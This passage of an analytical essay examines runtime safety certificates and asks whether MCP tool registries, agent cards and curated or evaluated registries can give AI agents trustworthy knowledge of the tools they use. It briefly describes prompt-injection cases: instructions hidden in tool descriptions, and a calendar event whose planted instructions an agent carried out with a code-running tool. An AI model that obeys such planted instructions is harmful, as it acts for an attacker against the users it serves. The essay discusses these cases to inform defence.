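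People are also much more likely to notice a wrong refusal than a wrong permission. A farmer whose baler refuses a safe tractor will complain to the dealer, and the maker can add a variant to the next certificate. A wrong permission looks like normal operation until somebody gets hurt, and in the invoice example the company might never find out.

Even an unnecessary refusal is safe only where doing less is safe. A baler can stop in a field, but a truck following another at 80 kilometres per hour cannot safely hand control to a driver who is looking elsewhere. Schneider and colleagues described this difficulty for cars that let the driver look away but may need the driver to take over. Critics doubt that such cars can work, because drivers may need more time to take over than the car's sensors can give them. The invoice agent has a milder version of the problem. If it drops to the default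 guarantee after sending a payment but before recording it, the clerk who takes over may pay the supplier again.

If engineers list what is allowed instead of what is dangerous, the system errs on the side of caution in some of the cases it would otherwise miss. It refuses anything without explicit permission, which security engineers call a fail-safe default. Schneider and colleagues similarly suggested monitoring whether a system is still within its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its designers intended it. This would catch a baler on a public road but not the fire hazard, because the laser and the anaesthesia machine both belong in an operating theatre.

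Engineers therefore still need to argue that the list is complete. According to *DesCert* (2022), a paper on designing software for certification, work on the requirements starts with a list of hazards and an argument that the list is exhaustive. Automated software testing has a related problem, because a certificate could omit a requirement it was supposed to justify. The method in *Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification* (2026) guards against this by reconstructing the requirements from the source files, independently of the test results. Engineers cannot check a hazard analysis this way, because no source file contains all the hazards of a machine.

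### The qualification problem

Artificial intelligence researchers ran into this difficulty when they tried to give programs common sense. John McCarthy called it the qualification problem. A general rule for when a rowboat will get someone across a river must require that the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken, and that they fit each other. Anyone can then think of a further requirement, and the rule becomes almost impossible to apply.

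In *Circumscription*, McCarthy noted that people and intelligent programs must often jump to the conclusion that the things they know to have a property are the only ones that do, and he formalized this reasoning. For the boat, it means concluding that the known obstacles are the only ones. McCarthy regarded such conclusions as conjectures that all the relevant facts are included. A program could act on its conclusion at once, or first look for facts that might change its plan.

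Adding a condition N to the certificate, meaning "nothing else is wrong", does not avoid the problem, because no sensor can measure N. If the software treats N like any other missing reading, N is false and the agent never pays an invoice by itself. If the engineers leave N out, they are in effect assuming that it is true. Every certificate that permits anything depends on this assumption, and the hazard analysis is the reason for believing it. McCarthy's careful program could go on looking for relevant facts, whereas a ConSert can only read the inputs its designers gave it.

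### Limits and defence of the method

Trapp restricted ConSerts to closed ecosystems and stated that they cannot safely connect arbitrary systems that follow different standards, because checks across several machines need a common protocol. Trapp and Schneider say that if unknown kinds of system may join during operation, there must be a way to analyse the hazards of their new forms of cooperation at runtime.

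How much of the safety work has to move to runtime depends on what was unforeseen. If a system changes its design in an unexpected way but keeps the same safety goals, it may be enough for the system to adjust its safety argument and repeat the tests. If the requirements change, the hazard analysis has to change too. The laser and the anaesthesia machine belong to this harder case if nobody has set a safety goal about fire.

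Trapp thought authorities were quite unlikely to accept hazard analysis by the machines themselves, assuming that acceptance falls as people hand over more responsibility. This estimate was qualitative because there was no practical experience to draw on. Rushby was more hopeful and thought an automated search for hazards was at least conceivable.

In *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, Kabir and Papadopoulos objected that such methods mostly apply where designers can foresee every configuration, which is impossible for a traffic system of connected cars, for example. They proposed a network of monitoring programs that share information, check whether their own safety models still fit reality, and can suspend certification when the models fail.

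Their worked example is less open than their criticism suggests. Three robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it, and they can swap tasks when a tool breaks. The designers do not know in advance which robot will do which job, but they know all three jobs, the eight possible states of each robot and the one requirement, that each workpiece goes through the steps in order. The example shows how to handle an unexpected arrangement of listed parts, but it includes no hazard that the designers had overlooked.

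The defence of ConSerts is that a completely static approach is worse. Schneider and colleagues explained that a ConSert turns an unknown context into a series of foreseen variants, which already brings significant gains in flexibility and performance. Without such variants, designers would have to ban tractor B even from the remote field. The static approach can also miss hazards, because its worst-case design starts from the same kind of list.

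A worst-case design does have a margin, however, that may happen to protect against things nobody listed. In the truck example, it would always keep a 22-metre gap, even when 11 metres would be enough. If a 4.5-metre car cuts into the middle, it has almost 9 metres on each side in the longer gap and just over 3 metres in the shorter one. The longer gap gives everyone more time to react, but it may also tempt more drivers to cut in.

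The defence is weaker when the alternative is analysing specific pairs of machines. Analysing every combination was too expensive, but someone who examined a particular tractor and baler together might notice a danger missing from the general list. Certifying a machine for a whole type of partner removes that chance, in exchange for letting the machine work with partners nobody has examined.

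## What do open registries tell an agent about the tools it finds?

An agent can use an entry in the official MCP registry to find out who published a server and how to connect to it. To learn what the server's tools do, the agent has to rely on the server's own descriptions, which nobody at the registry compares with the code.

### From the registry entry to the tool call

Suppose the company with the invoice agent wants a new source of exchange rates. It starts with a registry entry, a short file in a fixed format. According to the Model Context Protocol's registry overview, the entry contains a unique name such as `io.github.alice/rates`, the server's location, instructions for starting it, and details such as a description. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) notes that the registry limits this description to 100 characters.

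The registry lists servers but doesn't hold their programs. Some servers are packages that the host (the application in which the agent runs) downloads from a software library such as npm and starts on the company's computer. Others run on their operator's machines, and the host connects to them over the internet. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that in late August 2026, 49.7 per cent of entries offered only a remote connection and 43.6 per cent only a package.

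The host then asks the server for its tool list. Until July 2026, the two programs first had to exchange greetings and agree on a protocol version. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) change notes, each request now carries the information from that exchange. Servers must also answer discovery requests about their identity and capabilities, but hosts need not send one.

The server sets how long the host may reuse its tool list. If that period is 24 hours and the server replaces a tool after one hour, the host may keep using the old list for another 23. A host can also ask the server to announce changes to the list. Both arrangements depend on the server's cooperation, and neither covers a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same, like the converter that started keeping copies of invoices.

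Finally, the model chooses a tool from the list, and the host sends the call. The model cannot inspect the tool's code at this point, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stressed in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. According to the Model Context Protocol release post (2026), calls over the internet now also carry the tool's name in a separate header, so a company's gateway can allow or block tools by name. The gateway still cannot determine what a tool with a permitted name does.

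An agent can also look for another agent instead of a tool. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google contributed to the Linux Foundation, each agent has an Agent Card, a file that gives its identity and address and describes its skills. A directory of these cards provides a description of each agent's abilities before first contact, which an MCP registry entry does not. The agent's operator writes this description, and in both protocols such descriptions are mainly ordinary prose. A ConSert's software evaluates a chain of systems from the leaves upwards, but the caller cannot see the leaves here because the card omits the tools that the other agent will use.

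MCP's developers are working on a similar file called a Server Card. Tiwari (2026), who writes for a company that offers MCP testing tools, reported that the proposal was still open in September 2026. The card would give a server's identity, addresses and protocol versions. Its designers left out the server's tools because a fixed list would soon be out of date.

### What the registry checks

The registry checks that publishers control the names they use. According to the Model Context Protocol authentication guide, someone who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" may publish only under names that begin with `io.github.alice`. A company can publish under its web domain if it proves control of the domain with a DNS record or a file on its website. To publish under a GitHub organization's name, a person must be one of its owners, so ordinary members cannot overwrite its entries. If a server's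 name begins with a bank's domain, the publisher therefore controlled that domain.

The registry does not verify that a publisher controls the server address in its entry, and several entries may give the same address, according to Model Context Protocol's guide to remote servers. Alice could therefore list someone else's server under her own name, with a description she wrote herself.

The Model Context Protocol registry does not examine code and leaves security scanning to the package libraries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Users can report servers that contain malicious code or impersonate legitimate services, and the maintainers can then remove them. Under the registry's moderation policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not function, but not buggy servers or servers with security vulnerabilities. Under the policy, users should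 "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

The registry was still in preview at the end of November 2026, and its documentation warned that data resets might occur. The goals of the Model Context Protocol working group that runs it include a stable version of the interface. A certificate that used this registry's data would therefore depend on a source that might change its format or lose its records.

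### How much the entries change

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers with 72,606 published versions. None of the version records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. A server could therefore replace every tool it offers without changing its registry entry.

Kraishan therefore compared the descriptions, packages and remote addresses, which the records do contain. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 per cent had changed at least one of these fields. For 40.6 per cent, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or the destination changed. Many silent changes are probably harmless, since any rewording of a description counts.

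A change of address can matter more. Kraishan found 370 servers, or 4.2 per cent of those with several versions, that kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan judges that most were surely routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

These percentages exclude the 12,743 servers with a single version. Of all servers, including those, about 21 per cent had changed one of the three fields, and 1.7 per cent had moved to another host.

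Bharti tracked the registry using 120 snapshots from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Of the servers present at the start of a 30-day period, 11.9 per cent had a change to their entry by the end, and 3.3 per cent had a change to the description. After 89 days, 19.1 per cent had a change to their entry, although this figure comes from a few overlapping groups of early servers.

The daily rate gives a misleading impression of these changes. On a typical day, about 1.47 per cent of entries changed. If every change struck a server at random, the share of servers changed after 30 days would be:

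1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 0.358

The measured share is a third of that because the same servers change repeatedly. Among servers that Bharti observed at least ten times, three quarters never changed, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for 61 per cent of all changes.

Bharti found that rechecking the 5 per cent of servers with the most past changes would catch only about a fifth of the already known servers whose description changes next. About half of all description changes occur at new servers, which have no history. Bharti recommended rechecking a description whenever it changes and regularly sweeping the whole catalogue. These checks would still miss any change to a tool that leaves its registry text the same.

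The two studies suggest that a list of registry entries goes out of date fairly slowly, except for a few servers that change often. Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness, so such changes may be a useful warning sign. Popularity, as measured by GitHub stars, was nearly useless as a warning sign.

Although researchers have often demonstrated attacks that hide instructions to the model in tool descriptions, Kraishan's scan of the code of 14,353 servers detected none. The scanner searched for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions. It flagged serious weaknesses in 11.1 per cent of servers, or about 7.6 per cent after correcting for false alarms. Most of the flagged servers accept connections from the network without checking who is calling.

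### How many servers work, and what they declare about safety

Afsar tested whether servers in the registry run. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 active servers that run locally and are distributed through npm, then tried to start each one once, without repairs or passwords.

| Result | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and answered | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
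| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

Some of the 150 may have failed by chance, since each was tried only once. Even so, the number is high for a registry whose moderators say they remove servers that do not work. Afsar had earlier run the same test on 24 popular or officially recommended servers, and 16 started. Studies that begin with well-known servers are therefore likely to give too favourable a picture of the registry.

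The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools. Every tool had a valid description of its input format, so an agent would know how to call it. MCP also lets a server attach four safety hints to each tool, but 58.8 per cent of the tools had none. Of the servers, 72 annotated all their tools, 122 annotated none, and one offered no tools.

The four yes-or-no hints indicate whether a tool only reads, whether any changes it makes can destroy data, whether a call is safe to repeat, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that the defaults are deliberately cautious. If a hint is missing, the application should assume that the tool may change things, destroy data, be unsafe to call again and reach outside parties. This applies the closed-world rule in its safe direction, because the application does not assume a tool is safe when information is missing.

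This protection is limited because applications differ in how strictly they follow the defaults and servers can give false hints. The standard therefore requires applications to distrust hints from servers they have no other reason to trust. Even an accurate hint may be too coarse. The converter that keeps invoices could accurately be labeled read-only, because it changes nothing in the company's systems. It would also have to be labeled as dealing with outside parties, but so would a legitimate exchange-rate service that gets its rates from the internet.

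Afsar's test covers only local programs from npm, about 31 per cent of the registry. Remote servers seem to come and go even faster. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched eleven sources for live MCP servers on the public internet, and 41.6 per cent of those confirmed in one run in July 2026 had disappeared three days later. Remote servers may also be harder to inspect beforehand. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) tried 179 remote addresses and reached 76, of which 63 required credentials to list their tools. The sample is small, Sohail dates it to June 2025, and 53 of the 63 belonged to one commercial platform, so the proportion across the whole ecosystem may be quite different.

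### What tools declare and what they do

Shi and colleagues compared descriptions with code. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python, and 17,030 of these tools had a description that they could check. They called a tool inconsistent if it met either of two conditions:

inconsistent = (F_claimed ≠ F_actual) ∨ (E_actual ⊄ E_claimed)

F is what the tool is for, and E is the set of its effects on its surroundings. A tool meets the first condition if it does a different job from the one described, or does more or less than described. It meets the second if it has an effect that the description leaves out. A ConSert has no equivalent of the second condition.

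To test the conditions, a program collected each tool's code, including functions called up to three levels down. A language model then answered two questions: whether the description and the code were consistent, and whether they were inconsistent. A third query resolved any conflict between the answers. The researchers asked both questions because the wording biased the model. On tools they had labelled by hand, the model found only 47 per cent of the inconsistent ones when asked the first question alone. When asked the second, it found all of them but also raised many false alarms.

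The method flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93 per cent of the full set, and 35 per cent of servers had at least one. Most of these tools would fail to do what an agent expected but would not endanger anybody. The largest group, 35.4 per cent of those flagged, lacked functions they were described as having. Another 24.8 per cent had undeclared effects, which is about 470 tools, or one in forty of the full set.

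One flagged tool, which resembles the invoice converter, is described as converting a local PDF file to text, but its code uploads the file to an external service. Another is described as asking for the user's approval before it submits an order to a cryptocurrency exchange, but it submits the order without asking. Shi and colleagues didn't assume bad intent, since developers often change code and forget to update the description. An agent that relies on the approval step faces the same risk whether or not the mismatch is deliberate.

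The true rate is probably somewhat higher. The researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand and found 8 false alarms and 5 missed cases. If these proportions hold for all the tools with descriptions, the method missed about 380 inconsistent tools and wrongly flagged about 76, which would put the rate near 13 per cent.

According to Shi and colleagues, the closest earlier study, MCPDiff, examined 10,240 servers and looked mainly for behaviour missing from the description. Both their study and MCPDiff needed the source code. An outsider usually cannot confirm that a remote server runs the published code.

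### A fixed list in a growing registry

Afsar counted 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. This growth probably explains why Afsar's August total is larger than Kraishan's 21,643. Kraishan's snapshot is also from August, with no exact day given, and at 195 a day the registry would have passed 21,643 around 9 August. Bharti counted 18,966 active servers on 28 July, close to the total of about 19,270 that Afsar's two counts imply for that date.

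Suppose engineers had listed and examined every server in the registry on 22 August. If N is the number on the list and r the daily net gain, the unlisted share of the registry after t days is:

u(t) = r·t / (N + r·t)

After 90 days, 17,550 of 41,685 servers would be missing from the list, or 42 per cent. The unlisted share would reach half after about 124 days. The true share would be slightly higher, because a net figure leaves out new servers that replace deleted ones.

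If Bharti's 89-day figure still applies, about 4,600 of the listed servers would also have changed since the engineers examined them. Only 47 per cent of the registry would then be both listed and unchanged.

This calculation assumes that growth continues at the pace of one summer, and it includes servers that do not work. If new servers start successfully at the same rate as those in Afsar's sample, between 8,600 and 10,900 of the 17,550 would be usable, depending on whether servers that need credentials are included. Most importantly, the calculation counts individual servers, whereas a ConSert lists types of service. A ConSert could handle all 17,550 new servers if they offered only types it already lists.

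### What a certificate needs and what an entry supplies

The registry has no such types. The table compares the information a runtime certificate requires about a partner with the information available to an agent.

| Needed by the certificate | In the registry entry | In the server's tool list |
|---|---|---|
| Service type | No agreed types, only a short description | Tool name and description in free text |
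| Safety properties with limits | None | Up to four optional yes-or-no hints |
| Integrity level | None | None |
| Hazards that the partner can cause | None | None |
| Other services on which the partner depends | None | None |
| Signs that an earlier check is out of date | Version number, and a status such as "deleted" | Reuse period, and notices of changes to the list on request |
| Party responsible for the combination | None, only the publisher's verified name | None |

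The registry verifies only the publisher's identity, which a ConSert doesn't need. A verified name is still somewhat useful, because a company may trust certain publishers or want to know whom to sue. But it can't satisfy a demand for an exchange rate within 0.5 per cent of the market rate.

If the invoice agent's software applied its certificate strictly, X would be false for every converter in the registry, since no entry can contain the required guarantee. The agent would never pay an invoice by itself using a rate from a registry tool. The engineers could instead let a language model read the descriptions and decide which tools count as exchange-rate services, but the certificate would then depend on the model's guess about an unverified description. A converter that copies invoices would probably pass, because its description of the conversion is accurate.

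The wording of tool descriptions also suggests that common types are unlikely to emerge by themselves. Afsar compared the names and descriptions of 2,756 distinct tools and found no close match between tools on different servers, even at the loosest setting. The method compared words, so it counted two tools that do the same job under different names as different. A certificate that requires identical type names would also treat them as different.

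None of these studies measured how many new servers bring a new kind of function or a new kind of harm. Many of the 195 new servers a day could just offer more tools for searching files or reading a calendar. So the number of unlisted types after 90 days is smaller than 17,550, possibly much smaller, and nobody can count them until somebody defines the types.

### Who chooses the tools

An agent meets this problem only if it uses unvetted tools, and access to the registry does not mean that it does. Products can be open to outside tools in at least three ways. The host may offer only tools that its maker or the employer has approved. The user may install any server, and the model then chooses among its tools. Or the agent may search a registry and connect to a new server by itself, as the invoice agent did.

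The available evidence suggests that the first two arrangements are usual. The official registry is not meant for host applications to use directly, and its operators expect marketplaces to copy the entries, perhaps once an hour, and add their own selection and ratings. In the post on hints, the MCP project also reported that most applications treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions between servers. In these applications, once a person adds a server, the model can use it freely. As of March 2026, agents had no standard way to find out by themselves which websites offer an MCP server, according to *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism* (Serra, 2026), a proposal submitted that month to the body that standardizes internet protocols.

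Some hosts add their own rules. Anthropic requires servers in its directory to annotate their tools, including whether each tool is read-only and whether it can destroy data. An organization can also restrict GitHub Copilot to the servers in an approved registry, according to personal notes titled *Model Context Protocol Registry*. Such curated registries already cover part of the market, but whether they can restore a closed world is a separate question.

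Other evidence points towards more openness. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 agent products, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Eleven fully support extensions by outside developers, four partly support them, and one does not. The researchers were looking for open systems, so the sample is weak evidence about agents in general. All 16 products can carry out privileged actions on a computer or in the cloud. An agent with permission to run commands can download and start a package without going through a marketplace, unless somebody has blocked this.

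Users also disagree about what they need. According to the post on hints, developers of autonomous agents find confirmation prompts annoying and prefer to run the agent in an isolated environment, while large companies want more detailed safety information about each tool. The developers are more likely to let an agent start using a new server in the middle of a task.

All of this evidence concerns what products permit and what their makers recommend. The censuses count directory entries rather than calls by agents, and a server does no harm if nobody installs it. The median server in Kraishan's census had one GitHub star. The 42 per cent of the registry that would be unlisted after 90 days therefore probably overstates the share of calls that go to unlisted servers, though these figures don't show by how much.

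Installing every server by hand still does not produce a closed system. Suppose a company approves five servers, each with eight tools, the median in Afsar's sample. If their entries change independently and at the average rate, the chance that at least one changes within 30 days is about 47 per cent. The five servers also give the same agent 40 tools, or 780 possible pairs. In one harmful combination described in the MCP project's post, researchers hid instructions in a calendar event, which the agent read through a calendar server and carried out with a separate tool for running code. Both tools worked as designed, and approving them one at a time would not have revealed the danger.

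## Can agreed types and curated registries make the world closed again?

Closed ecosystems take long negotiation to build. Unrelated companies make farm machinery, and they had to agree on connectors, messages and names for what a tractor can do before Trapp and Schneider could design certificates that rely on those names. Agents may be at an earlier stage of the same process. MCP is about two years old, and agreed tool types, hazard lists and rules of responsibility could still follow, first within companies and later across industries. Until then, companies could use curated registries, whose operators admit only entries that have passed some check.

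Farming, trucking and medicine have all tried to build such a world, and their experience shows what it costs.

### Farm machinery

The early automated balers worked only with tractors that the baler maker and tractor maker had analysed together. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an association of manufacturers, now runs a scheme that works across brands. It launched in 2019, according to the news item *Aef's New Tractor Implement Management Landing Page Is Informative, User-friendly*.

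AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* describes a process that begins with a test laboratory checking the machine against the ISOBUS standard and AEF's guidelines. AEF then supplies a digital certificate for the manufacturer to build into the product, and the laboratory or the manufacturer certifies the product again with its final software. When a farmer first couples a tractor and an implement, each machine checks that the other's certificate is valid, and the two exchange a key. They check the key whenever the combination starts. If the check fails, the implement cannot control the tractor.

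This closes the world by limiting membership, since a baler never takes control of an uncertified tractor. The set of commands is also small. Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* lists hydraulic valves, the power take-off clutch, the rear linkage, forward and reverse, starting and stopping, and ground speed.

But the scheme does less than a ConSert. As AEF describes it, the machines check whether both certificates are valid, not whether the tractor's safety guarantees meet the baler's demands in a particular field. AEF provides a compatibility framework, and the manufacturers alone are responsible for safety. They still test real combinations. At an AEF event in Bologna, more than 350 software engineers used over 3,000 test slots in three days, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *Plugfest in Bologna, Italy Draws Over 350 Attendees for Interoperability Testing*.

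### Truck platoons

Europe's truck makers went further and analysed the hazards together. In the ENSEMBLE project, they aimed to let trucks of different brands drive in one platoon, a convoy linked by radio. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe* (2022), the project took 19 partners almost four years, with 20 million euros of EU support. They spent the first year on specifications and the last on testing (ENSEMBLE, 2022).

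*Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a truck without a brand. People from truck makers such as Scania and Volvo and from suppliers such as Bosch wrote it. Any company can build a truck that fits the specification, so a white-label truck is the kind of partner type that ConSerts need.

CORDIS's *ENabling SafE Multi-Brand pLatooning for Europe*, the project's final report to the EU, describes two versions of platooning. In the support function, every truck has a driver. Engineers built it into seven trucks and tested them on closed tracks and open roads. ERTICO reports that all seven drove in one platoon near Barcelona on 23 September 2021. In the autonomous function, which the partners specified but did not build, only the first truck has a driver.

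The joint analysis covered cars that cut in, which the formula for two trucks leaves out. When the system detects such a car, it widens the gap. The project still advised against long platoons near motorway entries, where other drivers have to merge.

The support function did not save any fuel. It keeps a gap of at least 1.5 seconds, or about 33 metres at 80 kilometres per hour, which is not much closer than trucks already drive. Savings are expected only from the autonomous function, with gaps of less than a second (22 metres). Only that version offers fleet owners a direct business case, mainly because it needs fewer drivers. The partners agreed on a safe system under existing rules, but most of the economic benefit would come from the autonomous function, which European law does not currently allow.

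ENSEMBLE also did not test whether trucks can cooperate safely when they have not been designed and tested together. Its engineers built all seven trucks to one design and spent months testing them together. The safety case covered only the tests and demonstrations.

### Medical devices

Hospitals have a stronger reason to connect devices from different makers. *Synchronizing an X-Ray and Anesthesia Machine Ventilator*, by Arney, Goldman and colleagues, starts from the death of a 32-year-old woman during gall bladder surgery. The anaesthetist had stopped the ventilator so that her breathing would not blur an X-ray, then was distracted by a jammed table and forgot to restart it.

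In 2009, they described a program that reads the ventilator's data and triggers the X-ray when the lungs are still, so that nobody has to stop the ventilator. They tested two methods of timing the X-ray, using a real ventilator, with a bellows in place of the lung and a webcam in place of the X-ray machine. The first method predicts the next breath from the breathing rate, and it worked up to about 25 to 30 breaths a minute. The second measures the airflow directly, and it worked only below 8 to 10 breaths a minute because the ventilator's data port, intended for fault diagnosis and record-keeping, gave only 5 to 10 readings a second.

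The trial showed that the idea was feasible, but the program would not have run with other devices, even similar ones. The researchers could not build a true plug-and-play system because the standards were unfinished.

*Prototyping Closed Loop Physiologic Control With the Medical Device Coordination Framework* (King, Arney and colleagues, 2010) describes a prototype safety system for pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers, where an overdose can stop the patient's breathing. The pump needs a new electronic permit every second to keep running. The control program stops issuing permits if the patient's pulse, blood oxygen or breathing rate leaves a preset range, and the pump also stops if the network fails. The oximeter was real, but the pump, the breathing monitor and the patient were simulated. Switching off is a good default for painkillers, but King and colleagues noted that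 it may not be for other treatments, such as automatic control of a diabetic's blood sugar.

Their work also offers some of the best evidence for shared lists. A programme at Massachusetts General Hospital had worked with clinicians to document more than 50 situations in which connected devices would help. One is the laser fire in enriched oxygen. The maker of either device could miss this hazard, but people who see both devices at the same operating table knew about it.

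Service-oriented Device Connectivity (SDC) is the current standard for connecting such equipment. It lets devices find each other on the network without prior configuration and exchange data once authorized (*Integration of a surgical robotic arm to the connected operating room*). Its technical basis came from a German project that began in 2012. A further set of standards is meant to define what each maker may assume about unknown partners. *Integrating machine-readable user interface requirements into open networked operating rooms* (Yilmaz, Stegemann and colleagues, 2025) reported that two of the set's four parts were finished, but those for alarms and remote control were still proposals. It also reported that few SDC products were on the market, and that all came from a single manufacturer or from companies that had made a bilateral arrangement and could share their risk documents.

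Yilmaz and colleagues also surveyed eight manufacturers. Seven would not share their risk management files with unknown participants in the network, but seven were willing to pass on selected risks in a standard, machine-readable profile of what a partner's controls must do. The sample was small and came from one workshop, and several of the manufacturers had heard of the profile beforehand. One manufacturer also objected that some safety prompts on its device depend on several formulas, which neither the profile nor SDC can express.

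If this pattern is general, companies will publish what their products do long before they publish how their products can hurt people. The hazard list is the part that a closed world most needs and that companies have the most reason to keep private.

### Approved lists and sub-registries

The simplest equivalent for agents is a list of servers that an employer allows. Sub-registries, the marketplaces and company directories that copy the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry, can serve the same purpose. The 8 April 2026 charter for the group that runs the official registry excludes ranking servers or choosing between them for users. Each sub-registry therefore sets its own standard of approval, and they share no common vocabulary for the results.

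An approved list closes the world differently from a ConSert, because it fixes the identity of each server and usually doesn't specify types or hazards. Like the early approvals for one tractor and one baler, it gives someone a chance to notice a danger in a particular product, such as a converter that uploads whole invoices, but the approval covers only that product.

A reviewer can check a package by reading or running its code. About half of the registry's entries offer only a remote connection, though, so the reviewer can test the answers but cannot see what the operator does with the data. A company could instead rely on a contract, an audit or the operator's reputation, as companies usually do when choosing a bank or a payroll provider. This works for a few dozen suppliers.

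### Registries that admit agents after evaluation

Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, proposed replacing one-off approval with a registry that keeps testing its entries. They built it on AgentCore, Amazon's cloud platform for running agents. Every agent in the registry is in one of five states:

| State | Meaning | What it takes to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Registered but not yet evaluated, and hidden from other agents | Registration, or an emergency return after a critical failure |
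| Approved | Ready for limited trials | Passing scores on every test |
| Published | In normal use, and other agents can find it | Repeated passing scores and a person's signature |
| Deprecated | On the way out | Falling scores, an overdue evaluation or a better version |
| Retired | Out of service, with its records kept | The end of a grace period, once nobody uses the agent |

To become Approved, an agent must score at least 0.90 out of 1 for both correct answers and correct tool use, 0.80 for keeping to its sources and 0.70 for helpfulness. It must also answer within 15 seconds and give harmful output in no more than 5 per cent of cases. An agent searching the registry for a partner receives only Published agents, so an agent that fails its tests no longer appears to potential partners. The system automatically evaluates any agent that has gone seven days without an evaluation. An agent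 that fails an evaluation moves to Deprecated.

Kang and Wang tried this with six agents for personnel questions, using three language models and two ways of hosting, and sent each agent five prompts. The four agents based on Anthropic's models reached Published status. The two based on Amazon's Nova Pro stayed at Approved because the model scored only 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations. Kang and Wang tested the seven-day rule by changing the dates in the records, and the system flagged the right agents.

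The trial shows that the system runs, which is all Kang and Wang set out to show, but its records contain some inconsistencies. One Nova Pro agent scored 0.80 for correctness in the first round and was counted as passing, although the threshold is 0.90. Under the definition of Deprecated, other agents can still find such an agent, with a warning, but in the account of the trial they cannot.

Five prompts are also far too few to enforce a 5 per cent limit on harmful output. An agent that gives harmful output 45 per cent of the time would answer all five harmlessly about once in twenty attempts (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the evaluators would need 59 prompts with no harmful answers.

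Kang and Wang put the cost of four evaluations a month at $2.10 per agent, and using 59 prompts instead of five would raise it to about $25, which is still affordable. The harder problem is the choice of tests. All the thresholds concern how well the agent does its job, so the converter that copies invoices would pass them all. Repeating the tests more often would not reveal the copying, which the hazard analysis also misses.

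### Descriptions vouched for by the operator

A company that lets its agent search among approved tools also has to guard against the tools' publishers, who write the descriptions that the agent searches and could word them so that their own tools always come first. *Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a program that sits between the agent and its servers.

In Cartograph's design, the company that runs the agent (the operator) has its own language model write a new description of every tool, then signs the descriptions cryptographically. The agent describes its task in plain words and no longer sees the whole catalogue. Cartograph ranks the servers by how closely their descriptions match the task, then ranks the tools on the best servers. The agent receives the top few tools with full instructions.

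The researchers ran Cartograph with 22 servers and 374 tools, mostly for security research. They wrote 49 queries, each with one correct tool. Cartograph put the correct tool in its top five results for 40 queries, while a simple keyword search did so for 29. The agent read about 475 tokens (word fragments) per task instead of an estimated 42,450.

These results support operator-written descriptions less than they seem to. The main test used descriptions from a fixed template, not a language model. On one server, all 29 tools had the same description, so a search could not distinguish them. Descriptions written by a language model for seven of the servers fixed this. But when the researchers mixed them with template descriptions for the other 15, the correct tool reached the top five for only 38 queries, because the servers with richer descriptions drew queries away from the rest.

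The signature records whose words the agent relied on, but Agyemang and colleagues state that it does not establish that a tool is benign. The operator's model generates descriptions from the list of tools that each server supplies, and it may use the publisher's description as a hint. If these describe a tool as a currency converter, the model's description probably will too. A false or incomplete claim can therefore reappear over the operator's signature, where people may trust it more. Descriptions based on the code could avoid this for packages but not for most remote servers.

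Cartograph also assumes a single operator. If several companies wanted to use each other's descriptions, they would need a system for issuing and revoking keys. AEF has built such a system for tractors, but its certificates also depend on a conformance test, and there is no agreed test for tools in general.

### Can approval keep up?

Reviewing the whole public registry would be expensive but possible. At the pace of summer 2026, about 195 servers join each day and about 96 existing entries change. If each review took two hours, that would be 582 hours of work a day, or 73 people working eight hours every day of the week, once they had cleared the backlog of 24,000 servers. A well-funded industry body could employ that many. But two hours would hardly be enough to find a deliberately hidden function, and this estimate doesn't include reviewing combinations of tools.

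A company needs far fewer tools. If it approves 200 servers and their entries change at the average rate, it has about 24 to recheck each month, or roughly one per working day. Registry growth therefore matters little to a company with a short list, but drift matters more, particularly in remote servers. Under Kang and Wang's seven-day rule, a harmful change at a random moment would go unnoticed for three and a half days on average, even if the evaluation included a test for it.

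A company can avoid some drift by fixing the exact version of each package, so the code stays as reviewed. It then has to review security updates before installing them. Customers of a remote server can fix its version only if the operator lets them.

How much usefulness the agent loses depends on whether the company could foresee the need. The company knows that the invoice agent will need exchange rates, so it can approve two sources instead of one. If each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently, both are down only 0.01 per cent of the time, and the agent gains little from searching an open registry. If nobody foresaw a need, the approved list has nothing to meet it, so a clerk has to do the work or the agent has to wait for a reviewer.

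Employees may also get around a slow review by installing tools themselves, and the company then loses the protection of a closed registry without gaining the convenience of an open one.

### A hazard list without a domain

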